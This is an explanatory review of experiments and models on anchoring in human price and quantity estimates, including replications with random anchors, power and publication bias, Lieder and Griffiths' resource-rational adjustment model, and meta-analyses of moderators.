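Yoon and colleagues tried to find out which difference in procedure had led to different results at MIT and UCLA. In their first study, 116 students priced six goods in a real BDM sale. The anchor came from either their social security digits or a card drawn from a deck of 100, and students took part either in class or in a laboratory. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised a student's average offer by 19 cents. Neither the source of the number nor the setting made a reliable difference, and the cards had at least as large an effect as the digits.

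In the second study, 44 students were told that they were taking part in a class activity and 38 that they were in an experiment. The anchor raised offers by 23 cents per dollar, and the description made no difference.

In the third study, 216 students drew a new card for every good, which separated the effect of the anchor from differences between students, as the original experiment did not. Willingness to pay rose by 26 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor. The effect was no smaller among students who had first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The continued effect of new anchors fits the suspicion that people are consistent only within a narrow range of choices, so it need not contradict coherent arbitrariness. Later anchors had little effect when Ariely and colleagues' students priced three similar noises, but having priced an art book does little to help someone price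 an electric toothbrush.

Students in the first two studies also estimated the market price of each good, and their estimates correlated with the anchor, though less strongly than their offers did. Perhaps the anchor changed what students thought the goods cost, which in turn changed their offers. But they estimated the prices after making their offers, so they may have chosen figures that made those offers look reasonable.

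When Yoon and colleagues combined their studies with those from MIT, Sweden and UCLA, the average correlation between anchor and offer was 0.27. UCLA was the only place without an effect, and no procedural difference they tested explained why.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made the anchor's randomness harder to miss. An experimenter brought a ten-sided die to each of 316 students in Amsterdam, who rolled it twice to produce a price. For example, a six and a four meant €6.40. The students said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated the least they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and those with low rolls asked for €5.79.

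Each extra euro in the anchor raised the price people would pay by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. All three of Yoon and colleagues' estimates lie above that interval. The anchors ran from zero to €9.90 and the wine cost €6.00 or €7.50 in the shop, so it is hard to argue that the anchors were out of range. The study still leaves room for some effect, because at 14 cents per euro, people would pay about €1.40 more for a €6 bottle after the highest possible roll than after the lowest.

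Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies that used real payments. The table shows some of their figures, for which they split each group of participants at the median anchor and compared the average prices of the two halves.

| Study | People | Task | Source of the number | Prices after high anchors, compared with low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Buying goods | Social security number | 71% higher |
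| Bergman and colleagues | 116 | Buying goods | Social security number | 43% higher |
| Yoon and colleagues, three studies | About 117 each | Buying goods | Social security number or cards | 30% higher |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 116 | Hearing a noise | Given without explanation | 29% higher |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Selling wine | Dice | 5% higher |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two studies | 79 each | Selling goods | Computer | No difference |
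| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Buying goods | Computer | 1% lower |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 108 | Selling lotteries | Computer | 4% lower |

Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchors change prices only when people think the numbers are informative. On this view, buyers too readily treat numbers as evidence, but their preferences may be stable.

The weak point is how they classified the studies. Every study in their "uninformative" group comes from UCLA or from their own laboratory. They put Yoon and colleagues' cards in a "questionable" group because the instructions did not rule out a link between the card and the true price. But Yoon's participants were told that the price would be "determined randomly", and the UCLA students were told little more than that a computer had generated theirs. Drawing a card is unlikely to seem so much more meaningful than pressing a key. Ioannidis's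 own online experiment of 2023 also counts against this reading, because a fuller explanation of the number strengthened the effect.

Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo (2013) provide better support in *Not all anchors are created equal*. They tested several types of anchor with familiar consumer products and found an effect only when they presented the number as a plausible price.

### Does real money help?

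People who have to pay the price they name have a reason to think harder about it. Brzozowicz compared real and hypothetical prices for a mascara that was hard to find in Polish shops. In the real version, groups of six bid in an auction where the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so it was best to bid one's true value. The anchor in the first two experiments was another participant's guess at the market price, and in the other two it was the real price of a similar mascara. The table gives average prices in zloty.

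| Anchor | Payment | People | Low or no anchor | High anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess of 20 or 70 | Real | 47 | 12.17 | 15.26 |
| Guess of 20 or 70 | Hypothetical | 51 | 23.00 | 21.92 |
| None, or real price of 68.42 | Real | 138 | 27.28 | 30.66 |
| None, or real price of 68.42 | Hypothetical | 150 | 33.99 | 38.81 |

Only the difference in the last row was significant. Real payment clearly made people offer less. Brzozowicz suggests that it also weakens anchoring, but these experiments can't show that. The real market price raised hypothetical offers by 4.8 zloty and real bids by 3.4, and the gap between these increases is far smaller than its margin of error. With the guesses, the high anchor went with higher prices only when the money was real.

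*Anchoring in Economics*, the 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides that Holm and colleagues cite, likewise found that financial incentives had no discernible effect on anchoring across 53 studies from 24 articles. It also found that the anchoring effect had declined since the early studies and was weaker when the anchor was random, when people were selling, or when the anchor was on a different scale from the price, such as a tax rate.

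These comparisons can't show what causes the differences in results, because the studies differ in many ways at once. The result for selling is particularly uncertain. Yoon and colleagues report that Sugden and colleagues found stronger effects on selling prices than on buying prices, but a meta-analysis by Ioannidis and colleagues found no difference between the two.

### How small studies exaggerate

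Low statistical power alone could explain much of why the early studies found larger effects than later ones, even if every researcher was careful and honest.

Suppose a high anchor raises bids by 10 per cent, and a small study measures this with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Its estimate must be about 14 per cent or more to count as significant, which is already above the true effect. Around 30 per cent of such studies will reach significance, and their estimates will average about 18 per cent. If journals publish only those, readers will think the effect is nearly twice its true size. A larger study with a standard error of 2.7 points needs an estimate of only 5.3 per cent. About 96 per cent of studies that large will reach significance, and their estimates will average very close to 10 per cent.

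The MIT experiment had this problem. With 55 students, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to be significant, which is also the average that Yoon and colleagues later found across studies. If that average is right, the experiment could find a significant correlation for any one product only when the correlation in its sample was at least as large as the true one.

Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that anchoring experiments on prices, including replications, routinely have less than 30 per cent power. They repeated an experiment that had reported a 31 per cent increase in bids, and raised its power from 46 to 96 per cent. By their calculation, this made the average exaggeration in a significant result seven times smaller. The new estimate was an increase of 3.4 per cent, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 10 per cent.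 Unlike Maniadis and colleagues' result, it is precise enough to reject the original figure, though not to establish whether there is a small effect or none.

Yoon and colleagues put the average power of the studies they combined at 90 per cent. This can differ so much from a figure below 30 because power depends on the size of the effect to be detected. A study of 116 people has about an 84 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.27, but only about a 19 per cent chance if the correlation is 0.1. The studies would therefore be large enough if the published effects are accurate, but much too small if those effects are exaggerated. Yoon and colleagues also based their estimate on separate results for each good, although the same people had priced all six, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it was.

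### How much arbitrariness is left

Anchors that resemble real prices do shift what people pay. Ioannidis and colleagues' comparison includes field experiments by Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, in which more than 19,000 people chose their own price or donation after seeing a suggested amount. High suggestions raised payments by about 13 per cent. This is compatible with stable preferences, because people can learn from a suggested donation what the organisation hopes for and perhaps what others give.

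Random numbers are the harder case for economists, and estimates of their effect in the better studies still range from zero to about 30 per cent. Students in Yoon and colleagues' first two studies would pay about $43 on average for a Bluetooth keyboard. If offers rise by 23 cents for every dollar in the anchor, considering $90 instead of $10 adds about $18 to the offer, and economists could not use Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to judge a purchase at any price within that band. If the shift is nearer the 3.4 per cent that Li, Weigel and colleagues found, the band is about $1.50 wide, and most economists could ignore it.

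The large, precise studies support the smaller figure, at least for ordinary goods. But they don't explain Yoon and colleagues' results with cards. In three separate studies with real sales, the cards shifted buyers' offers, including when each good had its own number. An experiment comparing cards and dice directly, with several hundred buyers for each, would be a better test than another comparison of studies from different laboratories.

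Even if the anchoring effect is small, people may not have fixed prices in mind. After stating their first price for the wine, the Amsterdam students traded bottles in markets of two or eight people and then priced the wine again. Their prices moved towards those of their trading partners, and the average distance from the group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. They may have been learning what the wine cost in shops, which would be sensible, or they may just have been conforming.

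The evidence is least settled for unfamiliar experiences. Coherent arbitrariness was always more plausible for these, because people know roughly what wine costs but have no such guide for an unpleasant noise. Ioannidis and colleagues list a 2010 experiment by Tufano in which 134 people priced a bad-tasting liquid, and high anchors raised their prices by only about 5 per cent. Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment, but with too few people to distinguish an effect half the original size from no effect.

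## Costly thinking and high stakes: whether stopping early is rational

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to think harder, but if thinking takes enough time and effort, it can still be resource-rational to stop while an estimate is too close to the anchor. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested a mathematical model of this idea that they had developed with Noah Goodman. If the model is right, people in anchoring experiments are making good use of limited time.

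### Adjusting by trial and error

The model represents what a person knows as a spread of probabilities over possible answers. Someone guessing vodka's freezing point might think −25°C is the most likely value and find temperatures less likely the further they are from it. If she could see this whole distribution at once, she would report the middle of it, but the model assumes she can only judge how plausible one value is compared with another.

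Statisticians have a similar problem when a distribution is too complicated to work with directly. They often use a procedure called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, and in the model people do something like it in their heads:

1. Start at the anchor.
2. Consider a random change, which is as likely to go up as down.
3. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, move to it. If it is less plausible, move to it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value, and otherwise stay.
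4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then report the current value.

Suppose the person has moved from 0 to −12 and now considers −16. She finds it more plausible than −12, so she moves there. She then considers −14 and finds it three-quarters as plausible as −16, so she moves there with a probability of 75 per cent. If she went on for long enough, she would visit each temperature in proportion to how plausible she finds it, and her current value would no longer depend on where she started. After only a few steps, it will usually still lie between the anchor and the middle of her beliefs.

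In this model people can adjust in both directions, with a specified probability of turning back, whereas in the older model they stop at the first plausible value. The model also addresses Strack and Mussweiler's objection that an already plausible anchor should have no effect. Someone who starts from a plausible house price takes a few small steps around it and reports a figure nearby.

The number of steps does not depend on reaching a plausible value. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman point out that no single standard of plausibility would suit every question. A person who accepts only values that she thinks have at least a 10 per cent chance of being right can soon settle on the number of days in a Martian year if she half remembers it, but she will never settle on the population of Chicago.

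### When another step is not worth taking

The remaining question is how many steps to take. In the model, the best number is the one that minimises

total cost after t steps = expected cost of error after t steps + t × cost of one step

In a simplified case, the anchor is 40 units from the person's best estimate, and each step removes 30 per cent of the remaining gap. The penalty is 3 for each step and 1 for each unit of error. The last column shows the results if the penalty for each unit of error is 2.

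| Steps | Units still to go | Cost of steps | Total cost, error costs 1 | Total cost, error costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 3 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 6 | 25.6 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 9 | 22.7 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 12 | **21.6** | 31.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 18 | 22.7 | **27.4** |
| 7 | 3.3 | 21 | 24.3 | 27.6 |

In the first case, the best number of steps is four, which leaves the estimate 9.6 units too close to the anchor. The first step removes 12 units of error for a time penalty of 3, but a fifth would remove only 2.9. If the penalty for error doubles, the best number rises to six, which leaves the estimate 4.7 units too close. Doubling the time penalty as well would bring the best number back to four, because only the ratio of the two penalties matters.

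Stopping after three or five steps instead of the optimal four raises the total by at most about 5 per cent. People therefore lose little by misjudging when to stop, but this also makes the theory harder to test. An experiment can easily show that people adjust further when errors are penalised more heavily, but showing that they stop at the best point would take very precise data.

The example assumes that the person knows how far she has to go, in which case a more extreme anchor would add little to her final error. Starting 100 units away, she would take seven steps and finish 8.2 units short. In the full model people don't know the distance, so they choose a number of steps that works well on average for questions of that kind. Someone who always takes four steps ends with 24 per cent of her starting distance left, which gives an anchoring index of 0.24. An index of about 0.5, the average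 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's fifteen questions, would correspond to two steps.

### Earlier findings that fit

The four researchers used the model to simulate ten findings from earlier experiments. They asked people online what they believed about each quantity, then looked for the step size and number of steps that best matched the published results. For Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the simulated anchoring index averaged 0.53, compared with 0.48 in the original data. The model also predicted fairly well which questions would have a high index, with a correlation of 0.62. For questions such as the one about vodka, where people supply their own starting value, both the simulated and the original estimates moved about 81 per cent of the way from that value to the right answer.

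The model explains why anchors influence people more when they know little. To someone with a vague idea of a river's length, 900 miles and 1,000 miles seem about equally plausible, so she is almost as willing to step towards the anchor as away from it. Her estimate wanders and moves away from the anchor slowly. Someone with a clear idea rejects most steps in the wrong direction.

This could also explain why Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not weaken the effect of the wheel. In one simulation, raising the number of steps from five to nine increased adjustment from 66 to 78 per cent of the distance when people generated the starting value themselves. When the experimenter supplied the anchor, adjustment stayed at about 44 per cent. People knew much less about the quantities in those questions, so a few more steps made little difference. If this is right, a single theory could explain both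 kinds of anchoring.

Selective accessibility could still operate alongside this search. The model describes how someone looks for a plausible value given what she knows, but an anchor might also affect which facts she uses to judge plausibility.

### Waiting for the bus

According to *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020), the model predicts that anchoring should be strongest when taking time is heavily penalised and errors are not penalised at all. The earlier findings do not test this directly. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman tested it with a task in which they controlled both penalties.

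Participants recruited online predicted when somebody would get on a bus. They saw the timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time the person reached the stop. In one scenario, the buses left at 8:01 and 8:21 on average, and the commuter sometimes missed the first one. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the scenario, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of these four combinations, with feedback after every prediction. The first experiment paid one cent per 100 points, so a prediction could earn at most one cent.

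In the first experiment, participants received no anchor. The researchers recruited 30 people for it and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. For the second experiment, they recruited 60 people and excluded 17. Before each prediction, participants in the second experiment said whether the person would leave before or after an anchor time, which was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus.

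The table shows how much predictions changed as the true departure times changed. If people predicted a departure four minutes later for a bus that left ten minutes later, the figure would be 40 per cent. Lieder and colleagues call this the relative adjustment, because they interpret it as how far people moved from the starting value towards the truth, as a share of the full distance.

| What cost points | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
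| --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |

The model predicts this order. The two middle rows are also close to each other in both experiments, as they should be if only the ratio of the costs matters. Time costs reduced the relative adjustment and error costs increased it, and neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

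It is less clear that these percentages measure anchoring. The computer drew each departure at random from the times that were still possible, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. The best prediction was something like the average of the possible times, which varies less than the departures. Even a perfect forecaster with unlimited time would therefore have scored below 100 per cent. A participant who hurried and ignored the question, clicking on the same spot every time, would have scored zero without having adjusted too little from an anchor.

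The supplied anchors had only a small effect. People predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after the later time and 10.0 minutes after the earlier one. If the buses ran 20 minutes apart, as in Jacob's case, the anchoring index is about 0.1. If people had started from the supplied times and covered less than a third of the distance to the truth, as the relative adjustments suggest, the two averages would have been about 14 minutes apart. When the researchers estimated the starting values from the predictions, they got 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, which are only about 3 minutes apart. Most participants probably did not start from the number they were given.

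A cleaner test would compare predictions after early and late anchors in each of the four conditions. Lieder and colleagues report how the costs changed the relative adjustment, but not how they changed the difference between these predictions. Röseler and colleagues also object that the task is so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that its effects may not be anchoring, and they note that Lieder and colleagues did not preregister the experiment.

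The experiments show that people give up accuracy for speed when speed pays, even for fractions of a cent, but not that they strike the best balance between the two. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two levels of each cost, so participants might simply have switched between a fast way of answering and a slow one.

### A month's income for a good estimate

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) raised the stakes much further. They recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi and offered some a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. The laboratory has a policy against deceiving participants, and two-thirds of the students could later recall the exact size of the bonus.

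About half the students did an anchoring task along with other reasoning problems. The last digit of a student's phone number determined the anchor. Students with a digit from 0 to 4 entered the first two digits of their year of birth, 19 or 20. The others entered 100 minus that number, 80 or 81. For each of two quantities, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the sun to Jupiter, students then said whether it was more or less than the anchor and estimated it. All the right answers lay between 0 and 100. One of the two questions counted for the bonus, and a student won it if her estimate was within 2 of the right answer.

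The table gives average estimates calculated from the published regression. The final column shows how much an estimate rose for each extra point in the anchor, which is equivalent to the anchoring index.

| Bonus | Seconds per question | Estimate after 20 | Estimate after 80 | Effect per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88 | 28 | 58 | 0.49 |
| 130 shillings | 98 | 23 | 52 | 0.49 |
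| 13,000 shillings | 121 | 26 | 56 | 0.51 |

Students answered the unpaid questions before they knew they could win anything, so the fair comparison is between the two bonuses, which the researchers assigned at random to whole sessions. The larger bonus made students spend 24 per cent longer on each question, but the anchor affected them just as much. Ariely and colleagues had also found a clear anchoring effect when they increased both the noises and the payments tenfold.

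Enke and colleagues write that their study directly tests and rejects the model of Lieder and colleagues. In the simplified example, multiplying the penalty for errors by a hundred raises the best number of steps from 4 to 17, which leaves a bias of less than a tenth of a unit. A bonus a hundred times as large should therefore have almost eliminated the anchoring effect. No student used the full 100 minutes allowed for the session, so a deadline did not stop them from thinking for longer.

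An estimate that was 10 minutes out earned no more than one that was 40 minutes out, so the bonus did not quite make errors a hundred times as costly in the way the example assumes. Suppose a student's beliefs about Jupiter follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 minutes. If the anchor pulls her estimate 15 minutes away from the middle, she has about a 5.3 per cent chance of winning on that question, and removing the pull completely raises her chance to 6.4 per cent. Since each question had a one-in-two chance of counting, this improvement is worth about 70 shillings with the larger bonus and less than one shilling with the smaller one. Seventy shillings is much less than a month's income, but it is about a sixth of the median student's daily income, which should have been enough to justify more than 24 extra seconds.

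How strongly the result counts against the model also depends on how much of that time the students spent adjusting. If they had spent all 98 seconds adjusting, then 24 per cent more steps would have reduced the effect from 0.49 to about 0.41. The experiment could have missed this, because its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 0.14. But the 98 seconds include reading the instructions. If that took a minute, thinking time rose by more than 60 per cent, and the effect should have dropped to about 0.31, which the data rule out.

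If thinking longer would have helped, the students fairly clearly did not think for as long as the stakes justified. It is less clear that the thinking they did was useless. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have found effort very unpleasant, been overconfident, or believed that more effort would not improve their answers. They found no sign that a larger bonus changed the students' confidence.

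Higher stakes helped with one of the other problems. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings in total and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 shillings. On this and a similar puzzle, the larger bonus raised the share of right answers from 38 to about 48 per cent. Anyone who checks the first answer can see it is wrong, because the bat would then cost 110 shillings by itself. In the anchoring task, a student has no similar way to check whether her estimate is too close to 80. Enke and colleagues think that overcoming many biases takes "the right way of looking at the problem", which extra effort does not easily produce.

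The model can account for some of this. The students had to work out for themselves whether the truth was above or below the anchor, and Simmons and colleagues found that a prize reduced anchoring only when people already knew the direction. But with so much more at stake, even slow progress should have been worth the effort. And even a student who knows nothing about Jupiter can work out that her phone number is irrelevant.

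Experts expected the stakes to matter more than they did. Before seeing the results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students predicted on average that performance across the tasks would improve by about 25 per cent with the smaller bonus and by another 25 per cent with the larger one. Their predictions for anchoring were among the least accurate.

### Why start from a random number?

Even if people take the right number of steps, they might be foolish to start from the anchor. In the simplified example, someone who starts 40 units away and stops at the best point has a total cost of 21.6. If she started from her own guess, only 15 units off, she would take two steps and her total cost would be about 13.4. Finding that guess would therefore be worthwhile at a cost of up to 8.2, which is almost three steps. People in control groups come up with guesses without any help, and on the Mississippi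 question their median guess was a much better starting point than the low anchor.

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman defend the choice of starting point partly by arguing that a weak version of the conversational argument applies even to the wheel of fortune. An experimenter probably wouldn't ask whether the share of African countries in the UN is above or below 65 per cent if he thought the answer was obvious, so the question suggests that he finds 65 at least possible. But the wheel set the number in the question, and a participant who believed this had no reason to think that the experimenter would have avoided one with an obvious answer.

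They also argue that consecutive thoughts are usually related, so the last number a person considered is often a sensible starting point. And if the anchor is the only number in mind, finding another may take as much work as adjusting from it. That seems most likely for people who know almost nothing about the subject. Someone who can't tell whether a river is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles may not be able to think of a better number quickly, and the anchoring effect is largest among such people.

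Sometimes the anchor is closer to the truth than the person's own guess would have been. People who had seen no anchor guessed, on average, that Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe in AD 953, about 500 years too late. Most of the dates that Russo and Schoemaker calculated from telephone numbers were closer. But this was luck, and it can't justify using a telephone number in general.

These arguments make it plausible that starting from the last number mentioned is a good habit, but they don't justify it for someone who has just watched a wheel stop and knows that its number is an exception. The researchers accept that nobody has settled whether people choose their starting points rationally, and they suggest experiments that could. One would give people a relevant and an irrelevant anchor to see whether they start from the relevant one. Another would make it easier for people to come up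 with a good starting value themselves. If people weigh effort against accuracy, they should then rely less on a bad number from the experimenter.

Some evidence suggests that people discard numbers that seem useless. Rüdiger Pohl found in 1998 that anchors had no effect on people who thought them implausible. But Strack and Mussweiler's students were influenced by the suggestion that Gandhi lived to 140, which is not a sensible place to start a search for his age at death.

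### Fitting the model to the data

A model with enough adjustable quantities can match almost any result. This one has two for each experiment, the size of a step and the cost of taking it, and the cost determines the number of steps. The best-fitting values vary widely. The best fit is 29 steps for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, but for one of the experiments by Simmons and colleagues it is 5 steps without a prize and 1,000 with one. In another experiment, people had to remember eight letters while they estimated, and the best fit makes each step about 1,500 times as costly as when they had nothing to remember.

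The same flexibility let the model fit results that now look doubtful. Two of the ten findings it fits are that warnings and a second mental task change how far people adjust from their own starting values. Larger studies by Smith and Norris and by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues have since found neither effect. The model fitted the effect of warnings by raising the number of steps from 8 to 28. If the original experiment had found that warnings made no difference, the model could have matched that by leaving the number at 8.

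Another doubt is that some of the match between the predicted and actual indices might come from the units of the questions rather than from how people think. The average step for the fifteen questions is 22.4 units, whether people are estimating miles, feet or babies. If these are the units in which people answered, 29 average steps could move an estimate of Chicago's population by no more than about 650 people. The model would then predict an index close to 1 for Chicago only because people gave the population as a number of people rather than in millions.

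The researchers reply that many small steps and a few large ones can produce the same adjustment, so large differences in the fitted numbers may not mean much. They also measured people's beliefs separately instead of choosing whichever beliefs fitted best. Some of the predictions used values from other experiments. For example, using the step size and number of steps from the fifteen questions, the model correctly predicted that estimates of Attila's defeat would rise steadily with the anchor, although it exaggerated the effect of the highest anchor. Its most important predictions, such as more anchoring when people are less certain or when time costs more, follow from its structure, whatever values the researchers choose.

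This is a fair defence of the general idea, but the researchers themselves point out that those predictions would follow from any procedure in which each step improves the estimate less than the last. Röseler and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people in a price negotiation reported every step they took away from the anchor. The steps became smaller, which fits a process with diminishing returns, but they all went in the same direction, whereas the sampling model predicts that people will sometimes turn back.

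Fumarola and colleagues derive insufficient adjustment from a different calculation. In their model, people begin with a belief concentrated on the anchor, which the researchers suggest is a quick way to simplify a difficult inference. In both models, people who stay near an anchor are using limited resources well, but the models differ on what those people are doing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, accept that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They propose to narrow these down by looking for the one that makes the best use of the mind's resources. That works only if researchers can determine the burden of thinking independently of the behaviour they want to explain. The bus experiments set that burden in advance, which makes them a better kind of test than the simulations, despite their other problems.

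### Rational by which standard?

Tversky and Kahneman judged people's answers by the laws of probability, and by that standard a number from a wheel should not affect an estimate at all. Lieder and Griffiths think this standard is too strict, because following those laws exactly can take more calculation than anyone could manage. They adapt a standard from computer science called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same test to people, with the mind and its limits in place of the machine. They call this standard "attainable by its very definition", because it requires only the best that a mind with those limits can do.

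The laws of probability apply to a person's beliefs on a single occasion, whereas the resource-rational standard applies to her method: how useful it is for making decisions in the situations she usually meets, weighed against the time it takes. An estimate can therefore violate the laws of probability even though the method that produced it is resource-rational. Lieder and colleagues go further and suggest that the anchoring bias may be consistent with how people ought to reason.

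The simulations do not establish that much. The model gives the best number of steps for someone who starts at the anchor, adjusts a single value and reports wherever she ends up. Bounded optimality requires her to do at least as well as she would with any other method her mind could use, and some alternatives seem to take little extra effort. In the simplified example, four steps always cover 76 per cent of the distance, so someone who starts at 0 and reaches 30.4 could divide by 0.76 and get 40, the correct answer. Real adjustments are erratic, so this correction would magnify random errors as well as remove the bias, and people seldom learn how far they tend to fall short. But going somewhat further than feels right would take almost no time, and it would help anyone who regularly stops too early.

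A defender could say that people's inability to think of this correction is another limit of the mind. Taken far enough, this reasoning would make every error optimal, because any method a person fails to use could count as unavailable to her. Lieder and Griffiths have more basic limits in mind, such as how fast people can process information. To show that anchoring is rational in their sense, researchers would need to specify those limits first and then show that no better method fits within them.

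Whether anchoring is rational also depends on which situations we count. A habit of starting from the last number mentioned may work well enough on average to make up for the mistakes it causes when that number comes from a wheel of fortune. This defence would be stronger if learning to recognise an obviously random number took a lot of effort, but there is no particular reason to think it does.

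The person who saves time by stopping early may not be the one harmed by the error. In the bus experiments, participants who stopped early lost their own points, whereas the German lawyers who rolled dice were deciding how long somebody else, though a fictional defendant, should spend on probation. If a judge settles on eight months when more thought would have led her to six, she saves a few minutes and the defendant serves two extra months. She can use the model to work out when to stop only after deciding how many minutes of her time those months are worth.

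## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Anchoring effects range from more than two standard deviations for some factual questions to almost zero for incidental numbers. Researchers have tried to explain this range by pooling fifty years of studies and by randomly varying many features of a single experiment.

### Half a century of results

Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884.

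The interval is narrow because it describes only the average, which is a poor guide to what the next experiment will find. Sampling error accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in results, and the rest comes from real differences between studies. If a typical comparison had 100 people in each group, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.57. Roughly two-thirds of them would lie between 0.26 and 1.39, and about one in fourteen would be below zero.

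Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the anchoring effect remained large after they corrected for it. They cite several standard correction methods. One checks for a shortage of small studies with weak results and fills in the missing ones. Another estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and gives them more weight. A third extrapolates from small and large studies to estimate what an infinitely large one would find.

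These methods work less well when true effects vary as much as they do here. Researchers testing an incidental anchor expect a small effect and recruit many people, while those repeating a classic question need few. Small studies would then show larger effects even if researchers published every result.

Unpublished data also suggest that publication bias is unlikely to have produced most of the effect. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected raw data from 41 studies, fewer than half of which belonged to an article or preprint. They found an average effect of 0.70 and no sign of reporting bias. Older studies may still exaggerate the effect, because much of the data came from after 2015, when psychologists had become more careful about selective reporting.

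### Comparing studies and assigning conditions

Schley and Weingarten found smaller or no effects for incidental anchors, random numbers and anchors from a different dimension. Effects were also smaller when researchers paid for accuracy, tried to debias people, or told them whether the answer lay above or below the anchor. In one experiment, asking about the Brandenburg Gate's width instead of its height removed about three-quarters of the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. In two legal studies, irrelevant anchors had about half the effect of relevant ones.

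An early version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reported a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, which now has its own paper, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. The researchers varied features that usually differ between studies and compared the effects of high and low anchors under each condition. The table shows their results beside those from the pooled studies.

| Condition | Anchoring effect in pooled studies | Anchoring effect in the experiment |
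| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor from a different dimension | Smaller | Smaller |
| Attempt to debias people | Smaller | Smaller |
| More knowledge of the subject | Smaller | Smaller |
| Second mental task (cognitive load) | Larger | Larger |
| More extreme anchors | Larger | Larger |
| People know which way to adjust | Smaller | Little or no change |
| Payment for accuracy | Smaller | Little or no change |

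The disagreement about payment shows why random assignment is better than comparing studies. Suppose the true effect is 1.0 in every study of facts and 0.4 in every study of prices, and that payment makes no difference. Economists usually pay people and psychologists usually don't, so suppose also that 70 of 100 price studies involve payment, but only 10 of 100 factual studies do. The average effect is then 0.48 in the paid studies and 0.85 in the unpaid ones. A researcher who compared those averages would wrongly conclude that payment reduces anchoring.

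Meta-analysts can adjust for differences between studies, but only for the ones they have recorded, and only if enough studies combine the relevant features. In the experiment, the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups should have differed only in the condition. The exception is knowledge, which the researchers measured by asking people how much they knew. People who feel knowledgeable may differ in other ways too. Preregistration also made it harder to report only the comparisons that worked.

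Other evidence supports the experiment on payment. Li and colleagues pooled only studies of prices, which removes the difference between facts and prices in the example, and found no discernible effect of incentives. In Nairobi, a bonus a hundred times as large left the anchoring effect unchanged. *Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) also found anchoring whether people paid real money or only imagined paying.

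The experiment could still have missed a modest reduction. If each person gave one estimate and half were in each condition, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would have been more sensitive if each person gave several estimates. The result is also compatible with the claim by Simmons and colleagues that payment helps people who know which way to adjust, because payment and knowing the direction could each make little difference on average and still matter in combination.

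### Which explanations fit

The researchers think their results fit insufficient adjustment and a noise-based account better than they fit selective accessibility. The results also fit poorly with an "attitudinal" account, which treats an anchor like a persuasive message that people may think about carefully or accept with little thought. On that account, an absurd number should lose its influence as a far-fetched argument does, but more extreme anchors had larger effects.

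That result is also hard to explain with one version of insufficient adjustment. If people stop at the first plausible value, someone guessing when vodka freezes should end up near −10°C whether she starts at 0 or at 50. So once an anchor is outside the plausible range, making it more extreme should not increase the effect. The sampling model of Lieder and colleagues explains the result better, because a person who takes a fixed number of steps finishes further from the truth if she starts further away.

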